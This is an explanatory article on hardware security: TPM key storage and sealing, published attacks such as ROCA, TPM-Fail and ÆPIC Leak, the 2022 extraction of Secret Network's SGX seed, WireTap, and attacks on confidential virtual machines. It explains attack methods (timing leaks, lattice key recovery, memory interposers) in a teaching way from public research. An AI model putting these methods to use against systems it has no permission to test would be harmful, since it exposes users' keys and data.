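Nearly all recent laptops contain a TPM, though few contain an HSM. In *TPMScan*, Svenda, Dufka and colleagues (2024) examined 78 versions of TPM firmware from six manufacturers. Some of these TPMs are discrete TPMs, which are separate chips on the motherboard. Others are firmware TPMs, which are programs that run in a protected part of the processor or its chipset. The newest are integrated TPMs, which have their own circuits inside the processor package. Cloud providers also emulate TPMs in software.

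### Keys under one seed

A TPM has very little storage, so it keeps most of its keys outside itself in encrypted form. It has to keep a seed, a large random number that never leaves it. From the seed it computes a storage root key, and it gets the same root key every time. When a program asks for a new key, the TPM generates one, encrypts the private half and hands over the result:

root key = Derive(seed, key type)

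stored copy = Encrypt(root key, private key)

The program saves the encrypted copy on disk. To sign something, it loads the copy back into the TPM, which decrypts it internally. A key can also encrypt other keys, so the keys form a tree with the seed at its root. A thief who takes only the disk can't use any of the keys. If the owner has the TPM replace its seed, every key in the tree becomes useless at once.

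Whoever creates a key decides whether it may leave the TPM. For their tests, Svenda and colleagues created keys with a rule that allowed copying, then had the TPM output them unencrypted.

A second root key, the endorsement key, identifies the TPM, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for it. Ideally this key would never have existed outside the TPM, but Svenda and colleagues found signs that Infineon and Nuvoton generate endorsement keys outside the chip and load them at the factory. STMicroelectronics' certification documents describe the same practice. A slow chip usually finds the primes for an RSA key in seconds but sometimes needs minutes, and the whole batch has to wait for the last chip to finish. Generating the keys elsewhere avoids this delay but gives an attacker another place to steal them.

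### A disk key that opens after a normal start

sigma star's *TPM on embedded systems pitfalls and caveats* (2026) explains that a TPM has 24 platform configuration registers, which record how the machine started. Software can't write a value into a register. It can only submit a measurement, the hash of a program it is about to run, which the TPM combines with the old value:

new = H(old ‖ measurement)

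H is a hash function and ‖ joins the two values end to end. The registers that hold the start-up record reset to zero when the machine restarts.

A much weaker function with small numbers shows the effect. Let new = (31 × old + measurement) mod 97, and let the firmware, the bootloader and the operating system have the measurements 12, 45 and 70. Then

31 × 0 + 12 = 12

31 × 12 + 45 = 417, remainder 29

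31 × 29 + 70 = 969, remainder 96.

The owner seals the disk key to the value 96. At each normal start, the register reaches 96, and the TPM decrypts and releases the disk key.

Now suppose someone replaces the bootloader with one whose measurement is 46. The register goes from 12 to 30 and then, with the same operating system, to 30 again (31 × 30 + 70 = 1,000, remainder 30), so the TPM keeps the disk key sealed. The false bootloader can't avoid being measured, because the firmware measures it before running it. It could try to submit an extra measurement that brings the register back to 96. With the weak function, 39 works. With SHA-256, the usual hash function, finding such a measurement would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

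After a normal start, the disk key stays in the computer's memory while the disk is in use. Sealing therefore protects a machine that is switched off or that someone has altered, but an intruder who takes over the running operating system can still copy the key.

### Updates change the registers too

The TPM won't release the key even if the bootloader with measurement 46 is the manufacturer's latest security update. The owner has to type in a recovery key, which somebody must have stored safely elsewhere. This is a nuisance on a laptop, but if a company updates a thousand servers overnight, all of them may need a recovery key before they can start again.

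The update program can avoid this by calculating the new register value and sealing the disk key to it before the restart. That works only if the program has information about every component that will change, and firmware often comes from a different company than the operating system. Microsoft's disk encryption, BitLocker, can also suspend its protection for one restart by leaving a readable key on the disk, which exposes the data if someone steals the machine during that time.

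Another option is to seal the key to a register that records which signing keys the machine trusts, instead of the exact programs it started. The disk then still unlocks after signed updates. But a thief can install an old signed bootloader with a known flaw, and the disk will unlock for it too unless the machine has a list of rejected versions that includes it.

### Speed, capacity and missing algorithms

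TPM designers did not aim for speed. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) reports about 130 milliseconds for an ECDSA signature on an Intel firmware TPM, or fewer than eight a second. Dividing the paper's other measurements by the processors' clock speeds gives roughly 190 milliseconds for a Nuvoton chip, 70 for one from Infineon and 45 for one from STMicroelectronics. A signature with a 2,048-bit RSA key took about 220 to 690 milliseconds. The login service that signs 10,000 tokens a second would need some 1,300 of the Intel TPMs.

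Newer hardware is not always faster. Svenda and colleagues tested two AMD processors from 2022 and 2023 with integrated TPMs based on Microsoft's Pluton design. One AES operation took 26 milliseconds with Microsoft's firmware and 210 with AMD's. A TPM typically accepts at most 1,024 bytes per call, so encrypting the 2 TB model from the AWS example on the faster of the two would take at least

2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,024 × 0.026 seconds ≈ 51 million seconds, or about 19 months.

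In practice the TPM seals a data key and the main processor does the encryption.

Many TPMs also can hold only about three loaded keys at a time. A web host with thousands of keys would have to swap them in and out constantly, and each swap requires a decryption inside the TPM.

Customers can't add algorithms to a TPM. In Svenda and colleagues' sample, nearly every version supported RSA and the curve P-256, but only 41 per cent supported P-384, and none supported P-521 or the hash function SHA-512. Newer models can drop algorithms, as Nuvoton's did with Schnorr signatures. The curves the researchers listed did not include Bitcoin's.

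Post-quantum support for TPMs exists mainly in specifications so far. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM standard, announced version 1.85 in March 2026 in *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks*. This version adds ML-DSA for signatures, including those of attestation keys, and ML-KEM for key agreement, including with endorsement keys. Version 1.07 of the group's companion *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification* defines which of these features a PC's TPM must have. It also lets more data pass between the TPM and the processor at a time, which helps with the larger post-quantum signatures.

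Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (August 2026) reserves the label "PQC-ready" for TPMs that meet version 1.07. A TPM that a secure firmware update can bring up to that level counts as "PQC-upgradable", provided the update process resists quantum attacks, since an attacker with a quantum computer could otherwise forge the update. The group's certification programme for such TPMs was not yet available, so buyers had to rely on vendors' claims. wolfSSL's *wolfTPM Post-Quantum Cryptography Release* describes a library that can already send the new post-quantum commands, although it needs a TPM that supports them.

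### ROCA: RSA keys with a pattern

An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes p and q. Anyone who can factor N can compute the private key. No existing computer comes close to factoring a 2,048-bit N made from random primes, but until 2017 many Infineon chips generated primes that were not random enough.

Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), had no access to Infineon's code. They generated large numbers of keys on smartcards with Infineon chips, exported the private keys and studied the remainders that the primes left when divided by small numbers. Every prime turned out to have the form

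p = k·M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is a known number, the product of the first few dozen primes or more, depending on the key length. Only k and a vary. A number of this form is never divisible by a small prime, so the chip has fewer candidates to test, and the researchers think speed was the likely motive.

The pattern is easy to see with 210 (2 × 3 × 5 × 7), which always divides M. A large prime can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but powers of 65537 leave only twelve: 1, 17, 47, 79, 83, 109, 121, 143, 151, 167, 169 and 173. Infineon's primes leave only those twelve remainders, and so does N, because multiplying two powers of 65537 gives another. With the full M, an ordinary key has practically no chance of fitting the pattern by accident. Checking a public key takes microseconds, and the check produced no false positives on a million keys from OpenSSL. It lets owners find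 their weak keys, but also helps attackers choose targets.

To factor N, the attacker guesses a. Each guess gives the remainder of p after division by M, which is as useful as knowing many of p's bits. A method published by Don Coppersmith recovers the whole prime once half its bits are known. The full M leaves far too many values of a to try, but the remainder also gives more bits than Coppersmith's method needs. The researchers therefore replaced M with a smaller divisor of M that allows far fewer remainders. The table gives the cost when the last guess is the right one, and the average cost is half that.

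| Key length, bits | Time on one processor core | Price on rented AWS servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 | 97 days | $76 |
| 2,048 | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3,072 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ years | $8 × 10²⁷ |
| 4,096 | 1.3 billion years | $366 billion |

The guesses are independent, so a thousand cores would factor a 2,048-bit key in 51 days at most. The researchers factored random keys of the two shortest lengths. For 2,048 bits, they generated 137,000 keys, used the known primes to pick the 24 that needed the fewest guesses, and extrapolated from those. They did not run a full attack on a random 2,048-bit key, but the number of guesses is exact and they measured the time per guess, so the estimate is probably sound.

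ROCA was hard to avoid on older TPMs, because the TPM 1.2 standard supports only 2,048-bit RSA. Of the 41 laptop models that Nemec and colleagues examined, ten had a TPM that produced weak keys. Someone who factors the storage root key can decrypt every stored key and sealed secret without using the TPM, so neither its registers nor a PIN protects them. The researchers concluded that a thief could decrypt a stolen laptop even if BitLocker required a PIN, but they did not test this.

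They also warned that a factored endorsement key would let an attacker pass off a fake TPM as real. The factory shortcut may have reduced this risk. The two endorsement keys that Svenda and colleagues had from the affected versions did not show the pattern, because Infineon had made them elsewhere. Later Infineon firmware generates sound keys, but owners still have to replace the keys the old firmware made.

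### TPM-Fail: keys recovered with a stopwatch

Moghimi and colleagues attacked ECDSA keys by measuring how long the TPM took to sign. The slowest step is multiplying a point on the curve by the one-time number k. Intel's firmware appeared to process k in groups of four bits and skip groups of zeros at the start. Signing took about a millisecond less when k began with four zero bits.

About one signature in 16 has such a k. The attacker collects signatures, keeps the fast ones and throws away the rest. For each of those kept, rearranging the signing equation gives

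k = s⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n

where only k and the private key d are unknown. A wrong value of d makes the k's look random, and 78 random numbers would all begin with four zeros only once in 2³¹² cases. There are fewer than 2²⁵⁶ possible private keys, so in practice only the right one fits. Lattice methods find it in about a minute without trying them all. To get 78 fast signatures, the attacker needs about 78 × 16 = 1,248 in total.

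The researchers first measured with full control of the machine, then as an ordinary user, and finally from another computer.

| Attacker's position | TPM | Signatures | Time to collect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Administrator of the machine | Intel firmware | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Administrator of the machine | STMicroelectronics chip | 39,980 | 80 minutes |
| Ordinary user of the machine | Intel firmware | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
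| Client of a VPN server | Intel firmware | 44,032 | About 5 hours |

In the last test, the server ran strongSwan, a common program for virtual private networks, and kept its key in the TPM. The attacking client repeatedly opened a connection, timed the server's signature and disconnected. It could have used the recovered key to impersonate the server. Both machines were on one fast local network, and an attacker across the internet would face much noisier timing. Connections within a cloud data centre are often about as steady as the one in the test.

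TPM-Fail needed only ordinary connections, whereas EUCLEAK required a probe held against an opened device. The researchers point out that a TPM with this flaw can make an application less secure than using no TPM, which is true for a server whose software library signs in constant time. The STMicroelectronics chip had a Common Criteria certificate under rules that explicitly cover timing attacks. Intel issued a firmware update in November 2019, and STMicroelectronics supplied a corrected chip that withstood the same tests.

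Five years later, Svenda and colleagues found a worse flaw in some of the same Intel firmware versions. The last 32 bits of k were identical in every signature, so an attacker could calculate the private key from nine signatures without any timing measurements. Intel had removed the flaw from later versions without announcing it, perhaps without knowing about it. Updating the firmware does not protect a key that has already been used, because anyone with nine of its old signatures can still calculate it, so the owner has to create a new key.

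### Listening to the wires

A discrete TPM sends the disk key to the processor over wires on the motherboard, usually unencrypted. When a thief switches on a stolen laptop, it starts normally, so the registers match and the TPM releases the key. A probe on the wires can then record it. Svenda and colleagues list demonstrations of this attack against BitLocker on three types of connection.

Requiring a PIN stops a thief from reading keys off the wires between the TPM and the processor, because the TPM releases nothing without the PIN. TPM 2.0 can also encrypt this traffic if the start-up software enables it. Firmware and integrated TPMs have no exposed wires, but they have other weaknesses. With a few hours of physical access to the machine, researchers extracted the entire contents of AMD firmware TPMs by briefly disturbing the processor's voltage.

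### Whose TPM is it in the cloud?

A rented virtual machine normally gets a virtual TPM, a program that the cloud provider runs. It is often faster than a hardware TPM. *SvTPM* (2019) reports that creating an RSA key took 5.17 seconds on average on a hardware TPM and 42 milliseconds on a virtual one. But the virtual TPM's seed is in the memory of the provider's computer. Moghimi and colleagues note that a virtual TPM runs within the hypervisor's trust boundary, so it still protects keys from an intruder in the customer's operating system. It does not protect them from whoever controls the hypervisor, who could read the seed and derive every key under it.

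Google's Shielded VMs and Microsoft's Trusted Launch machines follow this pattern. Their attestation shows that a virtual machine started with certain software, but the customer relies on the cloud provider for that assurance, rather than on a chip's manufacturer as with a physical TPM.

The two companies differ more in their confidential virtual machines. Microsoft puts the virtual TPM inside the machine's own protected memory, in a layer that the customer's operating system can't reach and the host is not supposed to be able to read. Customers have to trust the processor and Microsoft's code in that layer, but less of the host. Google's hypervisor provides the virtual TPM, so customers who want evidence that does not come from Google have to use the processor's attestation. *SvTPM* describes a third arrangement, with the virtual TPM in an Intel enclave on the host. This added about 5 milliseconds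 to creating a key.

AWS calls its virtual TPM NitroTPM. According to the AWS launch announcement, it offers the same functions as a discrete TPM, and the Nitro system isolates its secrets so that only the customer's instance (virtual machine) can use them. AWS controls the Nitro system, and the Nitro hypervisor signs the attestation document, as it does for Nitro Enclaves.

According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, registers 0 and 1, which generally record the first code to run, always contain constant values on AWS. This lets AWS, which controls that code, update it without locking customers out, but it also means customers can't use those registers to detect a change in the code.

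### Tying a KMS key to a machine image

Customers could already remove administrator access from their instances, but they could not verify that a particular instance was configured this way until AWS introduced instance attestation in September 2025 (AWS, 2025). Instance attestation extends the kind of check AWS already offered for Nitro Enclaves to a whole virtual machine.

The customer first builds a machine image, the template from which instances start. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* says the build process hashes the whole image, including applications and start-up code. The customer then copies reference measurements from the build into a KMS key's policy. AWS recommends registers 4 and 12 for a standard start, or register 7 with Secure Boot. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*, KMS then checks the instance's attestation document against that policy.

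As with an enclave, stolen AWS credentials alone are not enough to get the data key. But an intruder who takes full control of the running instance can request a genuine document and send it to KMS, because the measurements describe how the instance started and remain valid after the break-in. With a Nitro Enclave, the same intruder would still be outside the protected memory. Customers can reduce the risk by leaving remote login and other unnecessary programs out of the image.

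Routine maintenance also becomes harder. If an administrator installs a patch on a running instance and the change survives a restart, the measurements no longer match and KMS rejects the request. The customer has to build a new image for each patch, add its measurements to the key policy and replace the old instances. The policy has to accept both images during the changeover. If the customer forgets to remove the old measurements afterwards, the unpatched image can still obtain the key.

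The condition also doesn't cover signing. AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM* lists five operations that the condition applies to: decrypting, agreeing on a shared secret, and generating data keys, key pairs and random numbers. A customer can't tell KMS to sign only for a measured machine. The nearest substitute is to store the signing key encrypted and let KMS decrypt it for the instance, which puts the private key in the instance's memory.

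## One master key in many enclaves: Secret Network and Intel SGX

AWS releases data keys to machines in its own data centres. Secret Network gives its master key to machines that strangers own.

Secret Network is a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers, or nodes, maintain together. Most blockchains let anyone see every transaction and balance. Secret Network encrypts them, along with the data of its smart contracts, which are programs that run on the nodes. A node has to decrypt this data to run the programs, but its operator should not be able to read it, so the node decrypts it inside an enclave made with Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX).

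All the network's keys come from one secret of 32 bytes, the consensus seed, and every enclave on the network has a copy. From the seed, the enclaves compute a private key s, and the network publishes the matching public key s·G, where G is a fixed point on a curve. To encrypt a transaction, a user picks a one-time secret number u, turns the point u·(s·G) into an AES key, and attaches u·G to the encrypted transaction. An enclave can then compute the same AES key, because

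s·(u·G) = u·(s·G).

So can anyone else who knows s, for every transaction in the ledger.

### How a new node gets the seed

*SoK*, a study of attacks on SGX by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues (also published as SGX.fail), describes how a node joined the network in 2022. The operator's machine first loads the enclave's code and data into protected memory. The processor hashes the parts that the developer chose to measure to produce the enclave's measurement, MRENCLAVE. It also records MRSIGNER, a hash of the public key of the developer who signed the enclave.

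The new enclave generates a key pair and has the processor issue a report containing both identifiers. Intel's quoting enclave checks the report and signs it with the machine's attestation key, which only that enclave may use. At the time, Intel's attestation service checked the signature and reported whether the machine had known vulnerabilities.

The node published the verdict and its new public key on the blockchain. The enclaves of existing nodes checked that the verdict was acceptable and that the new node's MRENCLAVE matched their own. They then encrypted the seed under the new node's public key, so that only its enclave could decrypt it, and put the result on the blockchain.

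Running a node that proposed new blocks required a deposit of about $35,100, but a node that only followed the ledger and answered queries just had to pass attestation. The designers intended this, because services such as websites that display the ledger need such nodes.

An enclave loses its memory when the machine restarts, so it seals the seed to disk. A TPM seals to a record of what the machine started, but an SGX processor derives the sealing key from a secret in the chip and the enclave's identity:

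sealing key = Derive(chip secret, processor version, MRENCLAVE or MRSIGNER)

With MRENCLAVE, only identical code can open the file, so an updated enclave can't. With MRSIGNER, any enclave from the same developer can open it, which makes updates easy but lets whoever holds the developer's signing key write an enclave that prints the secret. Secret Network switched to MRENCLAVE sealing in version 1.18. In case a faulty enclave stops working, validators with 66 per cent of the voting power, or 11 of 25 on an emergency list, can approve a replacement. In principle, the same people could approve an enclave that reveals the seed.

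### The extraction of 2022

Van Schaik and colleagues used the ÆPIC Leak, a processor flaw that exposes leftover data, which can include enclave data that recently passed through the caches. SGX lets the operating system move an enclave's memory pages in and out, so whoever controls the operating system, which on Secret Network is the node's operator, can repeatedly send the pages they want to read through the caches.

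The network's community had believed the network was safe because its documentation required a type of server processor that the discoverers of the ÆPIC Leak had not attacked. The researchers bought a server with a recent Xeon of that type, found it vulnerable too, and registered it as an ordinary node. The network also accepted some machines that weren't servers, contrary to its documentation.

The researchers then extracted the key that sealed the seed. The flaw exposed only part of the processor's data, but AES keys contain enough redundancy to fill the gap. AES expands a 128-bit key into a series of round keys of four words each. If w₂ is the second word of one round key, and w′₁ and w′₂ are the first two words of the next, then

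w′₂ = w′₁ ⊕ w₂, and therefore w′₁ = w′₂ ⊕ w₂

where ⊕ compares two words bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The researchers could read the last three words of both round keys, and this equation gave them the missing first word. From one complete round key, they could run the expansion backwards to the sealing key and open the file with the seed.

They extracted the server's attestation key in the same way. They expected that an attacker with such a key could run a node on any computer, without an enclave, and still receive the seed.

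The seed had not changed since the network began, so it could decrypt everything since then. An attacker could reconstruct the balances and transfers of every user of the network's private tokens, view the hidden images in private NFTs (digital collectibles), or see pending trades and trade ahead of them. An attacker could not simply take funds, because the rules for ownership and new blocks did not depend on the enclaves. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, on the researchers' website SGX.fail, notes an exception for assets whose private data includes a password or key. To avoid harming users, the researchers decrypted only their own transactions on the main network. They proved they had held the seed by signing a message with a key derived from it, then destroyed their copies.

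### Why Intel still trusted the machine

The ÆPIC Leak had been public since 9 August 2022, but Intel's service still gave the researchers' server its best rating in October because of the way Intel fixes flaws in SGX.

Intel first writes new microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. SGX is designed not to rely on the operating system to install it, so the microcode has to come with the machine's start-up firmware. Each manufacturer must test and publish new firmware for each of its products, and the owners must install it. The processor derives its keys partly from the microcode version, so a patched machine gets new keys that someone who stole the old ones doesn't have. Finally, Intel changes its verdict on unpatched machines from "trusted" to "out of date". It delays this change to give manufacturers and owners time, and until then patched and vulnerable machines get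 the same verdict.

Intel had planned to make the change for the ÆPIC Leak on 7 March 2023, seven months after the flaw became public and 15 months after its discoverers had told Intel. After hearing from the SGX.fail researchers, Intel moved the date earlier, to 29 November 2022, though some popular servers and desktops did not get the change until January.

Some delay in patching is hard to avoid. Van Schaik and colleagues collected firmware updates from six manufacturers and looked for the fixes to six SGX flaws. Half of HP's fixes were available within 25 days of a flaw becoming public. The median manufacturer took 52 days to reach that point, and Lenovo took 125. These figures understate the delay, because they leave out products that never got a fix and don't measure how many owners installed one.

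When the verdict finally changes, each service has to decide how to treat unpatched machines. CyberLink, whose PowerDVD program plays 4K Blu-ray discs on PCs, accepted them because many of its customers would never update their firmware. The researchers therefore took an unpatched laptop processor from the 2015 generation and used Foreshadow, an attack published in 2018, to extract its attestation key. With that key they ran CyberLink's enclave code outside SGX, and CyberLink's server sent them the keys for decrypting discs.

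Foreshadow lets an attacker read any data in the processor's innermost cache, including enclave memory. It affected only older processors, but newer ones had other flaws. The table, based on the survey by van Schaik and colleagues, lists flaws that can directly or indirectly expose attestation keys. The last column gives the release years of the affected processors among the eight families they compared.

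| Flaw | Made public | Affected processors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreshadow | 2018 | 2015 to 2017 |
| CacheOut | 2020 | 2015 to 2019 |
| CrossTalk | 2020 | 2015 to 2020 |
| MMIO Stale Data | 2022 | 2015 to 2021 |
| ÆPIC Leak | 2022 | 2021 |

The CacheOut flaw led to *SGAxe*, an attack that used a stolen attestation key to pass off fake enclaves as genuine. So a project that adopted SGX in 2020 had good reason to expect another such flaw.

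Intel can also reject individual stolen keys, but this worked poorly when there were many of them. The attestation scheme of the time showed that a signature came from a genuine Intel processor without revealing which one. Each machine therefore had to prove that its key was not on the list of stolen keys, which took longer as the list grew. Van Schaik and colleagues calculate that publishing about 720,000 keys from one group of processors would make every attestation in that group take about an hour. They estimate that an attacker could do this for $36 million, or $50 a key.

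### How Secret Network responded

On 4 October 2022, within days of hearing from the researchers, Secret Network's developers revoked their access to Intel's attestation service so that no new node could register. An upgrade on 2 November ejected vulnerable nodes, deleted their secrets and admitted new nodes only if they had a safe type of processor. The original design had made the seed difficult to replace, but Secret Network replaced it in a later upgrade.

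Secret Network (2022) says the flaw affected fewer than 5 per cent of the nodes that had joined. About 20 affected machines had joined since the flaw became public, including the researchers' own. The developers traced nearly all the others to known operators with no bad intentions and were confident that no data had leaked.

SGX.fail is rightly more cautious. An operator with a safe node could have had its enclave encrypt the seed for a second, vulnerable machine without registering that machine on the blockchain. Secret Network considered such an offline attack implausible, but it could not have detected one by counting registrations. Known operators may also have kept a copy of the sealed file. Anyone with that copy and the unpatched machine that sealed it could extract the old seed years later, even if the original file had been deleted.

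The project reacted faster when another Intel flaw, Downfall, became public in August 2023. Secret Network (2023) froze registration again. It then proposed admitting only patched machines, weeks before 19 September, when Intel was due to change its verdict.

### WireTap: reading encrypted memory

In September 2025 researchers published WireTap, an attack for which no processor patch was available. They placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between a server's processor and a memory module and recorded the encrypted traffic with a logic analyser. The equipment, including the analyser, cost about $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives the time needed as under 45 minutes.

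WireTap exploited the deterministic memory encryption in Intel's server processors, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. If a program stores a number from 0 to 15 in an otherwise empty block of memory, only 16 ciphertexts are possible. An attacker who can make the machine store known values there can record their ciphertexts and later use them to identify secret values. By then Secret Network had moved to DCAP, a newer Intel attestation scheme that signs with ECDSA. Each ECDSA signature uses a secret one-time number, k, and an attacker who reads enough of k in this way can calculate the attestation key.

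The researchers extracted an attestation key from a server that Intel fully trusted. They used it to register a fake enclave on Secret Network's test network, and the enclave received that network's seed. They also attacked three other blockchain projects, Phala, IntegriTee and Crust. Crust pays its nodes for storing files, and SecurityWeek reports that a modified enclave could fake the proof of storage.

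A separate team presented Battering RAM, an attack that uses hardware costing under $50 and alters memory traffic instead of only recording it. *TEE.fail* (2025) reports that Intel considers physical attacks of this kind outside what SGX is designed to withstand, so owners can't expect the usual repair of new microcode and a new attestation verdict. Within a month, the WireTap researchers extended their method to newer servers with DDR5 memory.

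Secret Network had already stopped accepting new nodes, drawn up a list of trusted machines and replaced the seed again as a precaution. It later reopened membership in version 1.23, which let the network's voters admit new machines and accepted any machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Secret Network's current instructions, *Adding an Azure node*, require even Azure machines to be on the list.

Secret Network now has to find a successor to SGX without SCRT Labs, the company that developed the network. Blockworks' *Secret Token Transparency Filing* records that SCRT Labs left on 1 September 2026 and that the community voted to continue without it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, only one more generation of Intel's server processors will support SGX, with security updates into the early 2030s.

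### Limiting what one broken machine reveals

Copying a secret to many machines makes it only as safe as the weakest of them. Suppose each of 100 nodes has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the seed in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one leaks it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

Open membership is worse, because an attacker can join with the weakest machine the network still accepts instead of waiting for someone else's node to fail.

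The WireTap researchers recommended restricting membership, which Secret Network does with a list. A forged attestation is no longer enough to join, but someone has to decide who belongs on the list, and many blockchain projects exist to avoid giving anyone that power. Requiring machines to run in a large cloud makes it harder to attach an interposer, but the security firm Hacken points out that the network then has to trust the cloud provider and its staff.

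Changing the seed protects only what users encrypt afterwards. The old transactions stay on a public ledger that anyone may already have copied, and the old seed will always decrypt them. Separate keys for each period limit the loss. Hacken reports that Oasis, another blockchain that uses SGX, changes its transaction keys every period and lists this among its reasons for saying WireTap did not affect it.

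How the network produces the keys matters. If it derives every key from one permanent master key, a thief who gets the master key has them all. It could instead compute each key from the previous one,

keyᵢ₊₁ = Hash(keyᵢ)

and delete the old one. Someone who steals today's key can't calculate yesterday's but can calculate tomorrow's. Fresh random keys protect both, but the network has to distribute them every time. Old keys also help only if every node really deletes them, and a node that needs to decrypt the whole history can't.

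A network can also avoid giving any machine the whole key. In a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is a point on a line (or a higher curve) and each holder gets another point. Take the key s = 7, choose a random slope of 5, and calculate modulo 13:

share(x) = 7 + 5x mod 13

The three holders get the shares 12, 4 and 9. One share reveals nothing about the key, because every possible key has a slope that fits that share. Two shares determine the line, and so the key. The first two give 2 × 12 − 4 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 13, so the key is 7.

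The holders never have to put the key together. To decrypt a transaction on a network like Secret, an enclave needs s·P, where P is the point u·G that the user attached. The first holder returns 12·P and the second 4·P, and the enclave computes

2·(12·P) − 4·P = 20·P = 7·P

on a curve where adding a point to itself 13 times gives zero. It can now decrypt that one transaction but no others. The holders can also switch to a new line through the same key from time to time, so that an old stolen share doesn't fit a new one.

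This adds a network delay to every transaction, and the enclave that runs the contract can still read the contract's data. An intruder in that enclave can ask the holders to decrypt more data, although the holders can log requests and refuse unusual ones. The holders also need different kinds of hardware, because if they all use the same type of processor, a single flaw like the ÆPIC Leak can expose enough shares to rebuild the key.

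## Confidential virtual machines: TEE.fail, Fabricked and DDRop

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine much as SGX protects a single program, so customers can run existing software in a protected machine without rewriting it. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) notes that Azure, Google Cloud and AWS all offer SEV-SNP. These machines need far more protected memory than early SGX enclaves did. To provide it, Intel gave up two guarantees that early SGX offered, and AMD's design lacks them too.

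Between October 2025 and September 2026, researchers published three attacks that let a server's operator read a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation.

### How the processor protects the memory

The processor has a separate key for each confidential virtual machine and encrypts the machine's data on its way to the memory modules. The data is unencrypted inside the processor, but the hypervisor can read only ciphertext. On AMD's chips, a small extra processor called the Platform Security Processor (PSP) manages the keys and produces the attestations. On Intel's chips, trusted firmware called the TDX module manages the virtual machines. Intel's attestation relies on SGX enclaves, so a weakness in SGX can also undermine TDX.

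Encryption doesn't stop a hypervisor from overwriting encrypted data or swapping one piece for another. AMD's chips therefore use a Reverse Map Table, which the hardware checks when memory is accessed. It records the owner of each 4 KiB page of memory and what may write to it. On Intel's chips, the TDX module controls the page tables that translate a virtual machine's addresses into physical ones. Both kinds of table are stored in the same memory modules as other data.

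Intel encrypts memory with AES-XTS, which processes 16 bytes at a time:

ciphertext = AES(key, data ⊕ T) ⊕ T

T is a number that depends on the address, so the same data at two addresses encrypts to different ciphertexts. But the formula contains no random number and no count of earlier writes, which is why the two guarantees are missing.

### Equal data gives equal ciphertext

The first problem is the one WireTap exploited. A much weaker formula with small numbers shows how it arises. Let

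ciphertext = (31 × data + 17 × address + 9) mod 97

and suppose an attacker who doesn't know the formula can make the victim's program store known values at address 5. The attacker then watches the memory:

0 at address 5 gives 94

1 at address 5 gives 28

1 at address 6 gives 45

a secret bit at address 5 gives 28, so the bit is 1.

The third line shows the effect of the address, which doesn't protect the victim if the attacker compares values at the same address. With AES instead of the toy formula, the attacker still couldn't calculate the data from a ciphertext, but could recognise a ciphertext seen before. Encryption that mixed in a fresh number at each write would give a different result every time, but the processor would have to store all those numbers.

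### Old data passes for new

The second problem is a lack of freshness, meaning that the processor can't tell whether the data it reads is the latest version. Suppose the bit at address 5 now records whether a user may log in, and an attacker can prevent a write from reaching the memory:

the processor writes 1 (allowed), and the memory holds 28

the processor writes 0 (forbidden), but the write never arrives

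the processor reads 28 and decrypts it to 1

the user can still log in.

The old ciphertext is perfectly valid, so decryption raises no alarm.

Early SGX prevented this by keeping a counter for each block of memory and increasing it at every write. Other counters protected those counters, in a tree whose top stayed inside the processor. The tree grows with the memory it protects. If each counter block covers eight blocks below it, protecting 512 MB in 64-byte blocks takes eight levels and protecting 1 TB takes twelve. The tree takes up space and slows reads, since each read may need several more to check the levels above it.

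### Three attacks compared

A poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describes how their TEE.fail attack recovered private keys by recognising ciphertexts. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that uses software alone to prevent AMD's protection table from being set up. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes memory writes disappear.

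| | TEE.fail | Fabricked | DDRop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made public | October 2025 | April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Physical access | Needed to record memory traffic | None | One brief visit |
| Software under the attacker's control | Operating system | Hypervisor and boot firmware | Operating system or hypervisor, and boot firmware |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | None | $159 in parts |
| Tested on | Intel's 5th-generation Xeon, AMD's Zen 5 | AMD's Zen 5 (EPYC 9135) | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory |
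| Remedy | No microcode fix | Firmware updates from AMD | No simple software patch |

All three assume that the attacker controls the host's software, which is exactly the attacker confidential virtual machines are supposed to withstand.

### TEE.fail: recognising a key on the wires

Earlier work had put the cost of intercepting memory traffic at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and recorded the traffic with an outdated logic analyser of the kind sold second-hand. An Intel server needs at least eight memory modules, with a total of 16 channels, to run TDX. The equipment could record only one channel, so the researchers worked out which addresses used that channel and altered the operating system to place the data they wanted at those addresses.

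On Intel's servers, the researchers targeted the Provisioning Certification Key. A machine uses this private key to certify its own attestation keys, and Intel certifies the matching public key. A single enclave supplied by Intel holds the private key for both SGX and TDX.

The enclave signs with ECDSA, so the attackers needed the one-time number k. To multiply the curve point G by k quickly, a program prepares a table of small multiples of G, then works through k a few bits at a time and fetches the matching table entry for each group of bits. The attackers recorded the ciphertexts of the table entries, then saw which ones appeared at each step.

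With pieces of four bits, the table has 16 entries. If the attackers recognise entries 11, 4 and 7 in that order, they have

k = (11 × 16 + 4) × 16 + 7 = 2,887.

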